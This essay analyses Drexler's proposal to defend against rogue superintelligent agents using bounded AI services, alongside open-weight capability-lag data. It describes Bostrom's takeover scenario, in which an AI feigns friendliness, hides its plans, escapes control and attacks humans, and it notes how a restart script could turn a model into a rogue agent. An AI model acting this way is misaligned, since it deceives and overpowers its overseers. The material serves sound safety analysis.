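# Using superintelligent-level AI services to defend against rogue agents and stabilize the world

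## AI services, unified agents and the fear of a takeover

Many people who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence worry about a takeover, in which a highly capable AI system escapes human control and gains so much power that nobody can stop it. Much of the work on preventing this aims either to give such a system good values or to keep anyone from building it. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that people could instead first build very capable AI as limited, task-bound services and use some of them for security. He argued that the world could then contain a hostile superintelligent agent that appeared later. This argument holds only if the services come early enough and defenders can turn them into real protection, and neither is certain.

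### Bostrom's takeover scenario

Drexler was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the same institute. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares humanity's possible future with the present position of gorillas. Humans are weaker than gorillas but more intelligent, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. If machines surpassed humans in general intelligence, humanity's fate could depend on the machines in the same way.

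In *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, divided his takeover scenario into four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI", a system with some ability to improve itself, and initially do most of the improving themselves. Then the system becomes the main source of its own improvements and its ability rises sharply, which Bostrom and others call an intelligence explosion. Next, it prepares in secret by working out a long-term plan, pretending to be friendly and, if necessary, escaping human control. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps by killing the humans who might oppose it.

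In this scenario, nobody raises the alarm in time because the AI hides its plans during the covert phase. Bostrom calls the switch from cooperation to attack the "treacherous turn". *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Once it is smarter, it realizes that putting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would serve the goal better, and it hides this idea until nobody can stop it. Its earlier good behavior was poor evidence that it had the right goal, because a weak AI with the wrong goal would behave just as well.

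At the end of this story, the AI has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other areas large enough for it to dominate the world. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines the term more strictly, as having an effective countermeasure against every move an opponent could make. Writers on national security have since applied the idea to countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought in which a sufficiently advanced AI would yield new weapons and defenses that give this kind of advantage.

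Such an advantage is always relative to other actors. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique that breaks Bostrom's case into numbered propositions, includes the same condition in the first proposition, that a system will determine the fate of the world if it is intelligent enough *relative to other intelligent systems*. The remaining steps are meant to establish that gap: machine intelligence is easy to improve, so improvement accelerates, so one system pulls far ahead.

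Much therefore depends on what AI the rest of the world has. Drexler observes that discussions of the risk have commonly set a superintelligent agent against people who have no comparable AI of their own. Some of Bostrom's early readers also argued over this in *Superintelligence 7*, a thread Katja Grace (2014) opened on his chapter about decisive advantage. One reader offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and the Incas as proof that a few hundred men with better technology can bring down an empire. Others replied that the Spaniards were also helped by epidemics and large numbers of local rebels. But an AI could recruit human factions too, which weakens that reply.

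Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), estimated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became 1,000 times as productive, and would have a modest fraction of world output at 10,000 times. Another participant had objected that an AI need not outproduce everybody, because it could steal, or seize only the things that matter most, such as armies. Christiano answered that theft works only for someone who is better at it than the rest of the world. He granted that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the world of 2014, which was completely unprepared, but he doubted that the world would stay unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible, unless AI capability jumped rapidly and unexpectedly.

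A more basic objection is that intelligence may not bring power at all. Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who noted that before humans appeared, brains grew enormously without any spectacular gain in power, and who asked whether a supercomputer might compare to us as an elephant does to a mouse. Drexler's proposal does not depend on this objection. He grants that superintelligent systems could do extraordinary things, and considers who besides a rogue agent could do them.

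### Services and unified agents

In Bostrom's scenario, a single system is very good at tasks and also has long-range plans of its own. Drexler separates the ability from the plans. As the discussion site LessWrong defines his term, an AI service "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". For example, an engineer might give a valve-design service a specification, a fixed amount of computing and an hour, and it would return drawings and stop. The job doesn't require the service to acquire more computers or prevent anyone from switching it off next week.

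A unified agent is a single AI system that pursues open-ended goals in the world over a long time. (Drexler writes "AGI agent", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) More resources, such as extra computers, and protection from being switched off would help such an agent reach nearly any open-ended goal. Bostrom calls these aims convergent instrumental goals, and they are why he expects trouble even from agents whose final goals sound harmless. A rogue agent is a unified agent that acts against human interests and outside anyone's control. A criminal who misuses an AI service is also dangerous, but that danger comes from the criminal's plans.

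Drexler (2018), in a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, said that many services would themselves be agents in the ordinary sense. A self-driving car, for example, has to plan and make decisions, but its task is bounded. The unified agent differs from such services in its open-ended scope, not in its ability to act.

The division also does not depend on how good a system is. Drexler calls a capability superintelligent-level, or SI-level, when it goes well beyond that of the best humans at some task. The term describes performance and does not imply anything about a mind behind it. One of his examples in the talk was AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which he called superintelligent in the narrow domain of Go.

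Drexler argues that a system can have wide knowledge of the real world, not just of a small world like Go, and still do only a narrow task. His example is machine translation. It helps to know chemistry when translating a chemistry textbook, and a novel calls for some grasp of human motives, so he would like a translation system to know as much as possible about everything. But the system only turns text in one language into text in another, and then the task ends. Mathematically, it is a function from character strings to character strings. Developers narrow it further when they optimize it for quality and low computing cost, because that penalizes computation spent on anything else.

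Real systems already gave him some support. By 2016 Google's researchers had trained a single neural network to translate between twelve pairs of languages. They found that sentences with the same meaning had similar internal representations, whatever language they came from. A network that only translated had learned to represent something like meaning.

The translation example supports only the conclusion that broad knowledge does not by itself make a system scheme. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are as clearly bounded as translating a book, and guarding a country's computer networks day and night is certainly less so. He also warns that autonomous corporations could create enormous risks if they used similar understanding to pursue profit without constraint.

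Drexler's comprehensive AI services (CAIS) model treats general intelligence as a growing set of services, including the service of developing new services. A single service, such as translation, is not general intelligence, however good it is. In the talk, Drexler said that the C in CAIS, for "comprehensive", does the work of the G in AGI, for "general". Suppose an archive needs software that can read eighteenth-century land registers. Under CAIS, the archivists would describe what they want, and development services would ask for clarifications, suggest designs, build and test a system, and monitor it in use. The archive would receive a stable product, which would not need to be able to redesign itself because the systems that built it would stay with the developer.

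AI progress could still accelerate itself in this model, because services can take over the tasks that make up AI research. The improvements would be spread across a broad base of technology, with no single system rewriting itself. Whether AI development will take this course before capable autonomous agents arrive is disputed.

### Supercapabilities and superpowers

Bostrom lists six kinds of task that an AI would want to excel at if it meant to take control of the world: amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic production. He says an agent has a "superpower" in one of these areas only if its abilities there substantially exceed those of the rest of global civilization combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time.

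Drexler coined the word *supercapability* for an ability that is enormous by present standards. Any superintelligence would have supercapabilities, but it would have superpowers only if no one else had comparable abilities.

Suppose most computers run old software full of holes, and the people in charge of them would not notice an intruder. An expert hacker could then get into banks, power stations and ministries almost at will. If every defender were as able as she is, and had searched their own systems for holes before she arrived, she might still get in somewhere, but the same skill would no longer give her access to almost everything.

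Drexler made a similar point in the talk. A system that set out to take over the world would have to overthrow the government of China as a sub-task, presumably on the first attempt and against surveillance and AI of unknown quality. He thought an intelligent system would regard this as a bad plan.

These points clear up a confusion, but they don't show that the second hacker's world will ever exist. Drexler himself says that automated AI research could put the leader in AI far ahead of the runner-up, and that the leader might then gain a decisive strategic advantage. Equal skill also doesn't guarantee safety if attack takes far fewer resources than defense. And an agent with no superpower of any kind might still destroy a great deal, even if it couldn't dominate the world.

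Still, if one accepts the distinction, intelligence alone does not imply a takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, describes the risk of AI takeover as the risk that advanced AI might be "misaligned with and able to overpower humanity". Alignment research addresses the misalignment, while Drexler's proposal addresses the ability to overpower humanity, which depends partly on what humanity has prepared.

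### The security dilemma

Preparation is harder when the defenders are states that distrust one another. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, even when nobody intends an attack. A government that builds missiles to deter its neighbor could also fire them first. The neighbor cannot be sure of the government's intentions, so it builds missiles too, and both end up with more reason for fear. Drexler traces the dilemma to the offensive potential of systems that are called defensive, and notes that deterrence relies on offensive weapons.

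Advanced AI could make the dilemma much worse. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reconstructs the argument some Americans make for racing to superintelligence, which is that if it brings a decisive military advantage, the United States could not tolerate an adversary getting it first. Leaders in Beijing can make the same argument about the United States. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, warns that some leaders who fear a rival's AI-enabled monopoly on power may turn to preventive action, before the rival's project is finished. This is a problem for anyone who wants to protect the world with SI-level security services, because a state that builds them purely for defense will look to other states as if it is building SI-level military technology.

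### Why safe services would not be enough

Drexler does not think AI developers could remove the need for defense by sticking to services. He expects unified agents to be possible, and because so many people want to build AGI, he thinks somebody will probably build one unless others actively prevent it.

AI services would make dangerous agents easier to build. A collection of services that can develop any kind of software can, unless someone constrains it, develop a self-modifying agent with open-ended goals. Drexler accepts that this follows from the word "comprehensive" and says that the model extends to "the service of building unaligned AGI agents". Some people would have ordinary motives for ordering such an agent, and he mentions agents that maximize money as an especially difficult case. He also sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he worries that services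 working together might develop unintended agent-like behavior.

This conflicts somewhat with another of his claims, that unified agents would offer little of value that services could not provide. If he is right, fewer people will have a good reason to build one. But the cost of building one also falls, and a single builder who is careless or has a bad reason is enough to create a threat. Even if every service worked exactly as its developers intended, the world would still have to be able to contain an agent that someone else had made.

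## Drexler's proposal, step by step

Drexler explains how the world might restrain an unsafe agent in two short sections of *Reframing Superintelligence*. Section 29 describes the situation in which the agent would appear, and section 32 describes the defenses it would meet. He calls his account of the defenses an abstract sketch, "not a map of a road or a destination".

In section 29, Drexler reverses the order of events in the usual takeover story. People would already have SI-level advisers and security systems when a rogue agent appeared, and they could give those systems far more computers, sensors and equipment than the agent had. They also wouldn't have to hand over command to AI. Software might have to decide within a second how to shoot down a missile, but people could choose the overall strategy months earlier, from options AI advisers had prepared.

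### The four claims

The argument in Section 32 depends on four claims. First, superintelligent-level capabilities can come before unified agents. Second, people can use these capabilities to strengthen defensive stability, a state in which attacking is not worthwhile because defenses are strong and known to be strong. Third, if nobody opposes the preparations, the defenses can become very strong. Fourth, strong defenses can constrain hostile agents, including superintelligent ones.

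Drexler supports these claims partly with Bostrom's ideas. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Drexler infers that a highly intelligent system can be given a limited job, such as guarding a port, though people usually cite the thesis to warn that a brilliant machine could have a terrible goal. He also expects whole civilizations to pursue Bostrom's convergent instrumental goals, and thinks that with SI-level tools they could devote enormous resources to security.

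Societies already protect themselves with police, surveillance, military intelligence and arms control. To escape the security dilemma, Drexler imagines impartial security services that could only defend and would keep people physically safe regardless of what hostile actors wanted.

### The four steps

Drexler names four steps toward such a world: a design competition between attackers and defenders, deployment in advance, continuous surveillance and continuous protective measures. To see how these fit together, suppose a rogue agent earns money online, sets up a front company and rents an empty cannery, where it plans to build armed drones in secret. The defenders would have started preparing for this kind of attack years before the agent existed.

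In the design competition, a "red team" of AI services invents attacks and a "blue team" invents defenses. The teams start with physical simulations and existing knowledge of what technology can do. They produce a catalog of attacks and a set of designs for defenses that would stop them by a wide margin. For example, the red team might look for the least conspicuous way to turn money and an internet connection into thousands of armed drones. The blue team proposes tracking sales of explosives. The red team wins by making its own explosives, so the blue team starts tracking electric motors as well. The competition continues until the red team stops winning.

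Drexler suggests running these exercises in simulations that favor the attacker in quality, while giving the defenders a huge advantage in quantity. For example, the red team's machine tools might work perfectly the first time, while the blue team has a hundred times as many machines. He asks for an ample margin of safety but doesn't explain why. The reason is probably that every simulation contains errors, and underestimating attackers does much more harm than overestimating them. Defenders who overestimate attackers waste money on protection they don't need, but an underestimate may go unnoticed until a real attack succeeds. The defenders must really have the simulated advantage in quantity, however, because a win with a hundred times as many machines shows little about a world in which they have only twice as many.

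Favoring the attacker also can't help with an attack that nobody has thought of. Drexler accepts that a thorough search would require something close to what Bostrom calls technological completion, at least on paper, which means the teams would have to design nearly every important thing that anyone could ever build. This would be hard even for superintelligent services, and it would leave the defenders with a catalog of the best possible weapons. Drexler doesn't discuss in section 32 how they would keep the catalog from leaking.

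The defenders then build working systems from the winning designs before anyone needs them. By the time the agent rents the cannery, motor manufacturers are already reporting large orders and interceptors are in place near the cities. Drexler wants these systems to have more than adequate equipment and computing power. He sees this as a case of what Bostrom calls differential technology development, which means deliberately developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Taxpayers would probably have to fund the systems while the threat was still hypothetical.

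Surveillance lets the defenders work out the most physical harm an untrustworthy actor could do. Suppose the front company has bought 6,000 motors. If each drone needs four, the cannery can build at most 1,500 drones. The defenders can work this out without knowing what the tenant intends, or even that it is an AI. But the estimate fails if the cannery can make its own motors, and then they must count copper wire and magnets instead. The red team's catalog lists the substitutes to look for. Drexler wants these upper limits to be reliable but not too cautious, because overly cautious defenders would treat ordinary factories, such as those making washing machines, as weapons plants.

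Finally, the defenders use these limits and the blue team's plans to decide what to do. If local defenses can stop 5,000 drones, a possible 1,500 may require only an inspector's visit. If they can stop only 500, the defenders may have to seize the motors or restrict who can buy them. Drexler expects crude security to require strong interventions or tight limits on people's resources, and well-designed security to require milder measures. Strong defenses could therefore leave people freer, because the defenders could tolerate larger potential threats.

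The agent might respond by renting a hundred canneries under a hundred names. Each would look harmless, but together they could produce 150,000 drones. The defenders would then have to find out which companies are linked, or limit the total number of motors on sale.

### The argument as premises

Drexler doesn't write the argument out formally. It seems to need at least six premises, some of which he leaves in the background:

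1. SI-level services will exist, or readily could, before any SI-level unified agent. (Forecast)
2. People can use these services to plan and run defenses without the services turning into rogue agents or colluding against them. (Engineering)
3. SI-level design work can find nearly all the ways in which a hostile agent could gain dangerous physical power, and a workable defense against each. (Engineering)
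4. An agent cannot dominate the world without physical power that defenders can detect and limit. (Engineering)
5. The people who control the services will choose to build the defenses in time, and no powerful actor will stop them. (Political)
6. The defenders will keep up their surveillance and their advantage in resources for as long as somebody could build a hostile agent. (Engineering and political)

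Conclusion: a hostile superintelligent agent that appears after these preparations need not be able to take over the world.

Drexler's premise about timing is that SI-level services "will (or readily could)" come before SI-level agents, a phrase he uses in both sections. "Will" is a forecast, while "readily could" means only that people have the option of developing services first, and somebody might still choose otherwise. If only the weaker claim is true, the argument also depends on a political condition, that people hold back from building SI-level agents until the defenses are ready.

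His conclusion is similarly cautious. He says only that a well-prepared world "need not be vulnerable" to a takeover. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his more recent essays, describes his work as an attempt to show readers what people could build, which is not quite a prediction or a prescription. An argument that the world *will* be safe would need a stronger version of nearly every premise.

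Drexler's argument depends even more on the word "unopposed", which appears in his heading for the claim about preparation. The paragraphs under that heading mainly discuss the resources a civilization could use. If he means that no hostile superintelligence exists yet to sabotage the work, this follows from developing services first. But rival governments already exist, and the security dilemma gives them a reason to obstruct anyone who builds an overwhelming defense. Many citizens may not want the surveillance either. Drexler explicitly sets aside questions about people's perceptions, preferences and opportunities at this point, so his argument gives no reason to expect the preparations to go unopposed.

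The premise about physical power is also open to doubt. Social manipulation is one of the six skills on Bostrom's list, and an agent that won over the officials in charge of the interceptors wouldn't need a factory. Drexler could reply that the surveillance covers every untrustworthy actor, human or not, but then someone would have to watch the defenders too.

### Living with agents that have other values

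If the premises hold, people could be safe without first giving every AI good values. Drexler says his plan does not assume that anyone has solved how to align AGI agents. He prefers it to putting one well-meaning agent in control of the world, which he doubts people would ever trust.

People already live alongside others who don't share their values. A shopkeeper, for example, relies on locks and the police to protect her from burglars. This works partly because burglars are no cleverer than everyone else. Drexler's proposal tries to preserve that balance by giving defenders superintelligent-level AI services.

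He applies the same reasoning to AIs that might be persons. In section 29 he writes that some possible AI systems, including computer emulations of particular human beings, would deserve moral treatment as persons, and that people could do grave harm by accident if they denied it. Some writers have suggested that security would require stunting such beings, enslaving them or preventing them from existing. Drexler thinks that strong security services would make this unnecessary. Human and computational persons could live under the same "effective yet minimally-restrictive law", which those services would enforce.

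Minimal restriction is in some tension with surveillance that must limit what anyone can build. Persons who can copy themselves would also strain the defenders' advantage in resources, because a small group could become very large within a month. Drexler doesn't address either problem there. He discusses what Bostrom calls mind crime, the harm that people might do to minds running inside a computer, and suggests that people may need SI-level help even to understand what counts as harm to beings so unlike themselves. They could get that help from systems that are not minds, without necessarily adding to the problem.

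In his 2018 talk, Drexler placed AIs with the moral standing of people among the problems that would remain once the world was stable. This order suits his argument, but nothing guarantees it. Developers might accidentally create AI persons before any security services were ready, and the law would then have to deal with them without the protection that is supposed to make tolerance safe.

### What Drexler leaves open

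Drexler writes that his analysis "necessarily raises more questions than it can explore". He calls the security services impartial but doesn't say who would appoint their directors or hear complaints against them. He mentions that constitutional orders would have to be entrenched and that several systems of law could exist side by side, but leaves both for others to work out.

These questions are more urgent than their place near the end of section 32 suggests. Security services that can watch what everyone builds and overpower anyone may themselves have what Bostrom calls a superpower. Whoever controlled them could take over the world more easily than a rogue agent could. Having several such services might avoid this, but their controllers would have to trust one another not to attack, which brings back the security dilemma.

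Drexler also doesn't say how the world would become stable. He asks how powerful actors who dislike risk might come to see their interests as close enough to agree on a plan, and he tries to answer that question in much of his later work.

### From safe tools to a defended world

The idea goes back to about 1990, when Drexler told Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee, about some strategies for managing untrustworthy AI. Minsky told him to write them up, but Drexler put it off for about 25 years.

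In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) supposed that AI was about to improve itself rapidly, that nobody could tell what the systems knew, that people would use them anyway and that nobody had solved the problem of controlling them. He proposed having such a system produce the smallest program that could still learn in a general way. ("MDL" stands for minimum description length, a measure of how short a complete description of the program can be.) To become that small, the program would have to leave out whatever it didn't need for learning, including vocabulary, geography and plans for acting in the outside world. People could then teach each copy one subject, such as aircraft design, and reset it after every task so that it didn't accumulate other knowledge.

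He hoped this would buy time, and that the resulting specialists might help people manage superintelligence. He first proposed security services in the documents he wrote between 2016 and 2018, which became *Reframing Superintelligence*. He kept the older method there as a fallback for developers who had already come close to building something dangerous. In the 2018 talk, Drexler said security systems could someday be "both benign and effective, and therefore stabilizing", provided people prepared them beforehand and many actors had compatible goals.

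In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) considered protection against hostile AIs the most important thing superintelligent services could offer. He pictured some services detecting a rogue agent, others planning how to get rid of it, and military research services designing weapons to fight it. His version is closer to an emergency response than Drexler's, in which the defenders do much of their work before the agent appears.

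Alexander wondered whether services could do such jobs without becoming agents. Planners preparing for a nuclear attack have few past cases to learn from, and those preparing for the first attack by a superintelligence would have none, so an AI planner would need something like common sense. Alexander reported Drexler's view that even such broad reasoning can be a service, though perhaps one that needs a new kind of AI. Alexander also suspected that training in simulated worlds might produce agents more easily than services, and that an intelligence free to decide what to examine next might outperform one that wasn't. He came to no firm conclusion. His doubts concern only the premises about timing and about keeping services from turning into agents.

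Drexler later argued on the Alignment Forum for organizing AI services as "open agencies", in which people guide AI systems that plan and carry out the work, as an alternative to single opaque agents. In *Security without dystopia* (2024), he proposed ways to detect threats such as bioterrorism and rogue AI without exposing everyone's private life. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he urged states to prepare for a late pivot from arms competition to verified defense.

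Drexler's confidence in defense seems to have grown. In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), he offers as a truism that "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." He writes that even if nobody could stop an engineered pandemic once it had begun, AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and prevent anyone from making the organism. But "properly positioned" makes the statement almost impossible to refute, because after any successful attack one can say the resources were in the wrong place. Drexler concedes that this much power to intervene suggests dystopian possibilities, and says that advanced AI will have to help govern it.

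Drexler's January 2026 essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* brings these ideas together. The main danger is now an AI arms race between states rather than the hostile agent of section 32. He also puts less emphasis on security services and more on what he calls implementation capacity, the ability to design, produce and deploy complex systems at scale. He argues that states with enough of this capacity could quickly build defenses so extensive that attack would be pointless.

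The essay also offers a reason for rivals to cooperate, which section 32 did not. Drexler expects AI to make the world so much richer that fighting over shares makes little sense. Suppose two rivals each hold half of the world's wealth, and each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them (logarithmic utility). If the world's wealth then grows a thousandfold, a rival that keeps its half gains about ten doublings. Seizing nine tenths of the total would add less than one more doubling, and the rival would risk losing everything in the attempt.

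The calculation is only as reliable as its assumption about what states value. Drexler jokes that such figures may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred national soil. He also accepts that wealth alone would not make anyone secure, and that rivals would still need working defenses and a way to check that nobody was preparing to strike.

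## Whether services would arrive before autonomous agents

Drexler's plan asks people to finish most of their preparations before a rogue agent appears. His argument is mainly about the order of events, but the plan also depends on how much time passes between them. Three claims about timing are easy to run together:

- AI services come before AI agents.
- Services good enough for defense come before agents dangerous enough to require it.
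- The gap between those services and those agents is long enough to build and install the defenses.

The plan works only if services arrive long enough before autonomous agents for people to act on what the services find. Suppose a service that can find every vulnerability in a country's power grid goes on sale in March, and in April somebody releases an agent that can exploit them. The service came first and was good enough, but the grid's operators had only one month to repair equipment they may replace only every twenty years. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose "AI for AI safety" program also depends on such a gap, calls it a sweet spot.

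The plan could work even if some kinds of agents arrive before the services. An agent that can only book flights could appear years before any superintelligent-level service without threatening anyone. So the spread of AI agents in the 2020s does not by itself refute Drexler. The plan depends more on when agents become dangerous and what defenses are in place by then.

### How long a lead the defenders need

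The defensive lead is the time during which defenders have a capability that attackers still lack. For any one weakness, the lead is long enough if

L > F + R + D

where L is the lead, F is the time it takes to find the weakness, R is the time to design a remedy and D is the time to deploy it.

Suppose defenders have a 180-day lead over attackers, and a popular email server has a flaw. An AI service finds the flaw in 10 days, engineers take 20 days to write and test a fix, and most companies install it within another 90. Those companies finish within 120 days, 60 days before attackers catch up. But a hospital that must recheck its medical equipment after every update might take 300 days to install the same fix. It would finish after 330 days, 150 days after attackers catch up, and would be exposed during that time.

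Suppose the defenders want to protect their cities from drones with interceptors. The red team needs 30 days to work out the attack, and the blue team needs 60 days to design an interceptor. Building the factories, training the crews and installing the equipment takes another 900 days. The total is 990 days, more than five times the lead. Even if AI cut the red and blue teams' time to zero, the remaining work would have to go more than five times as fast to finish within the lead.

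AI services can probably speed up the search and design work more than deployment, which depends on budgets, factories and the habits of organizations. Attackers often have less to deploy. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic of releasing dangerous models points out that a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

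Publishing a fix can also use up defenders' lead, because it shows attackers where the hole was. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's collection of its research on downloadable AI, reports that a model called GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

Defenders can gain time by starting before an attack is possible. They can predict that a city will want protection from drones without having a superintelligent drone designer. Drexler's red teams are meant to anticipate such threats. If they look far enough ahead, defenders could have a lead of years even when attackers are only months behind in AI. The defenders would then have to pay for interceptors based on a forecast.

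### Why Drexler expected services first

In the usual takeover story, an AI improves itself until it can outwit everyone. Drexler points out that such a system would have to be good at AI research before it was good at world politics or at planning a seizure of power. Its developers would therefore have an excellent automated researcher before they had a system capable of dangerous scheming. They would know how to run it from running weaker versions, and they could use it for work on translation, chip design or security software. An agent would be only one of the many products they could have it build.

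He also thought services would be easier to reach. They would grow out of the gradual automation that developers were already doing, while people generally expected a self-improving agent to require conceptual breakthroughs. Demand would also favor services, because armies and companies compete by getting particular things done, which doesn't in itself require an agent with open-ended goals.

Drexler also expected some warning. He thought developers would meet modest surprises from AI before enormous ones, just as low-power nuclear chain reactions came before nuclear explosions and small aircraft crashed before large ones. But he added that if the world already had enough computing hardware for broadly superhuman performance and lacked only the software, change could be faster than anything in the past.

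These are fairly good reasons to think that people could have services before agents, but they are little help in estimating how long the gap between the two would last. The argument from automated research may even imply that it would be short. If the same technology can produce either services or an agent, both become possible at about the same time, and the gap lasts only as long as everyone who has the technology chooses not to build the agent. The argument from demand is also weaker than it looks, because agents offer little extra value only once good services are available. Somebody who found a way to build a general agent before then could use it to earn profits that no service had yet captured.

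### What foundation models changed

*Reframing Superintelligence* came out in early 2019, a month or two before OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argued that the CAIS model had missed something important. He had taken it to mean, though Drexler may not have intended this, that companies would train a separate model from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate, and that automation would spread slowly through the economy.

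Training a separate model for each task made some sense when training took little compute. Once a capable model needed around 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, doing this for every task would have been extremely wasteful. Developers instead trained a foundation model, a single large model that learns from very broad data, and then adapted it to particular tasks with much less compute.

Barnett used invented prices to show why this affects timing. If automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, ten tasks cost $10 trillion, and companies automate them slowly. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but ten tasks cost only $1.009 trillion and the eleventh costs another $1 billion. In the second case, companies can automate almost nothing for a long time, then quite quickly become able to automate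 almost any task.

Attacks are among the tasks that become cheap. If engineers can adapt a model to find and repair flaws, a criminal can adapt it to exploit them at little extra expense. Under the older picture, defenders might have had an excellent flaw-finding service for years before anyone paid to develop an offensive version.

Barnett did not expect a single system to take over the world, and he thought the core of Drexler's model might still be correct. He also accepted that generality comes in degrees, since each GPT model had been more general than the one before. He guessed that developers would need between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training compute to get from a model that could barely automate a few valuable tasks to one that could do almost everything people do. He expected a fast takeoff if the true figure was at the lower end of that range.

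Barnett expected only a few firms to build the best foundation models, because training them costs so much. This makes them easier to control and could help defenders get access first. But most AI systems would then be built on a handful of base models, and a fault in one could carry over to every system built on it. Those systems could include both a security service and the rogue agent it was guarding against.

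Drexler had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, but in a reassessment published in 2023 he acknowledged that one language model could translate, summarize, answer medical questions and write code. He saw this as compatible with his model, since a general system is easy to adapt to a narrow role. But he conceded general agents now looked easier to achieve than he had thought. He also said language models had significantly weakened, though not defeated, his argument that a unified agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services.

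### How short the step to an agent is

Turning a language model into an agent takes little extra engineering. A programmer gives the model a goal and some tools, such as a web browser and a place to run code. A simple program carries out each action the model writes and sends back the result, and the model then writes its next action. Companies now sell their leading models in this form, and customers use these agents for long jobs such as building software.

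Britain's AI Security Institute tests the same models as services and as autonomous agents. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes 70 short tasks, such as working out what an unfamiliar program does, and a set of longer exercises in which a model attacks a simulated network by itself. One is a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 computers, which the institute estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The simulated company has no staff defending it, so success doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended one.

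The institute ends each run after 100 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text), which costs about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Because the attacking model has one task and a fixed budget, it is a service by Drexler's definition, as are most of the products that companies sell as agents. If "agent" means a workflow of this kind, Drexler's expected order still holds, because superintelligent-level services could yet arrive before a superintelligent unified agent. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he still maintains that people can steer such capabilities through structured workflows, "without autonomous agents pursuing their own agendas".

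Services would still come before agents, as he argued, but the gap between them has shrunk. Suppose somebody writes a script that restarts the model whenever its budget runs out, gives it the notes from its last session and tells it to keep making money. This requires no new invention. The result would be a nuisance if the model were weak, but it could be a rogue agent if the model were at a superintelligent level. So how soon a dangerous agent follows a powerful service now depends less on further research than on who can get hold of the model.

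### How far attackers are behind

A company that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for such scripts, ban the people who run them and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options if it releases the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones. AISI describes this lag as "preparation time" for defenders, and it is the closest thing to a measurement of their lead.

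Researchers usually measure the lag by taking the best open-weight model's score and finding how long ago a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag this way for December 3, 2026. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it had grown by a day every day since. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

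| Date | Measured by | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General capability | About 3 months |

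Earlier in 2026, open-weight models were roughly eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions, but four to six months behind on public tests. One possible reason is that some developers trained their models on material too close to the public questions.

For defenders, the hacking figures are more useful than the general ones. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its 2026 result suggests that the lag was shrinking. Epoch AI's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two groups used different tests, so it is hard to tell whether the lag has grown again. AISI thinks its methods slightly underestimate open-weight models. It also warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

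The hypothetical email fix would take 120 days to reach most companies, so it would arrive just as attackers caught up if the lag were four months, and with time to spare if it were seven. The hospital would be too late in either case, and the interceptors would be more than two years late. A new generation of closed models gives defenders a new head start, but this doesn't help those who take longer to deploy than the head start lasts. They would be installing protection against attacks from several generations earlier, unless their red teams had anticipated the later ones.

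The real lead could be longer than these figures because, as Raschka notes, AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company can share such a model with defenders first, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. Open-weight models also help defenders who cannot get the closed ones. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used one to help defend itself during a breach.

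But the lead could be zero. A rogue agent might come from a frontier model, if thieves stole the weights or the developer lost control of it. It would be as capable as the defenders' best services from the first day. The defenders would have to rely on the defenses they had already installed and on having far more computers and equipment than the agent.

### The strongest defenses come last

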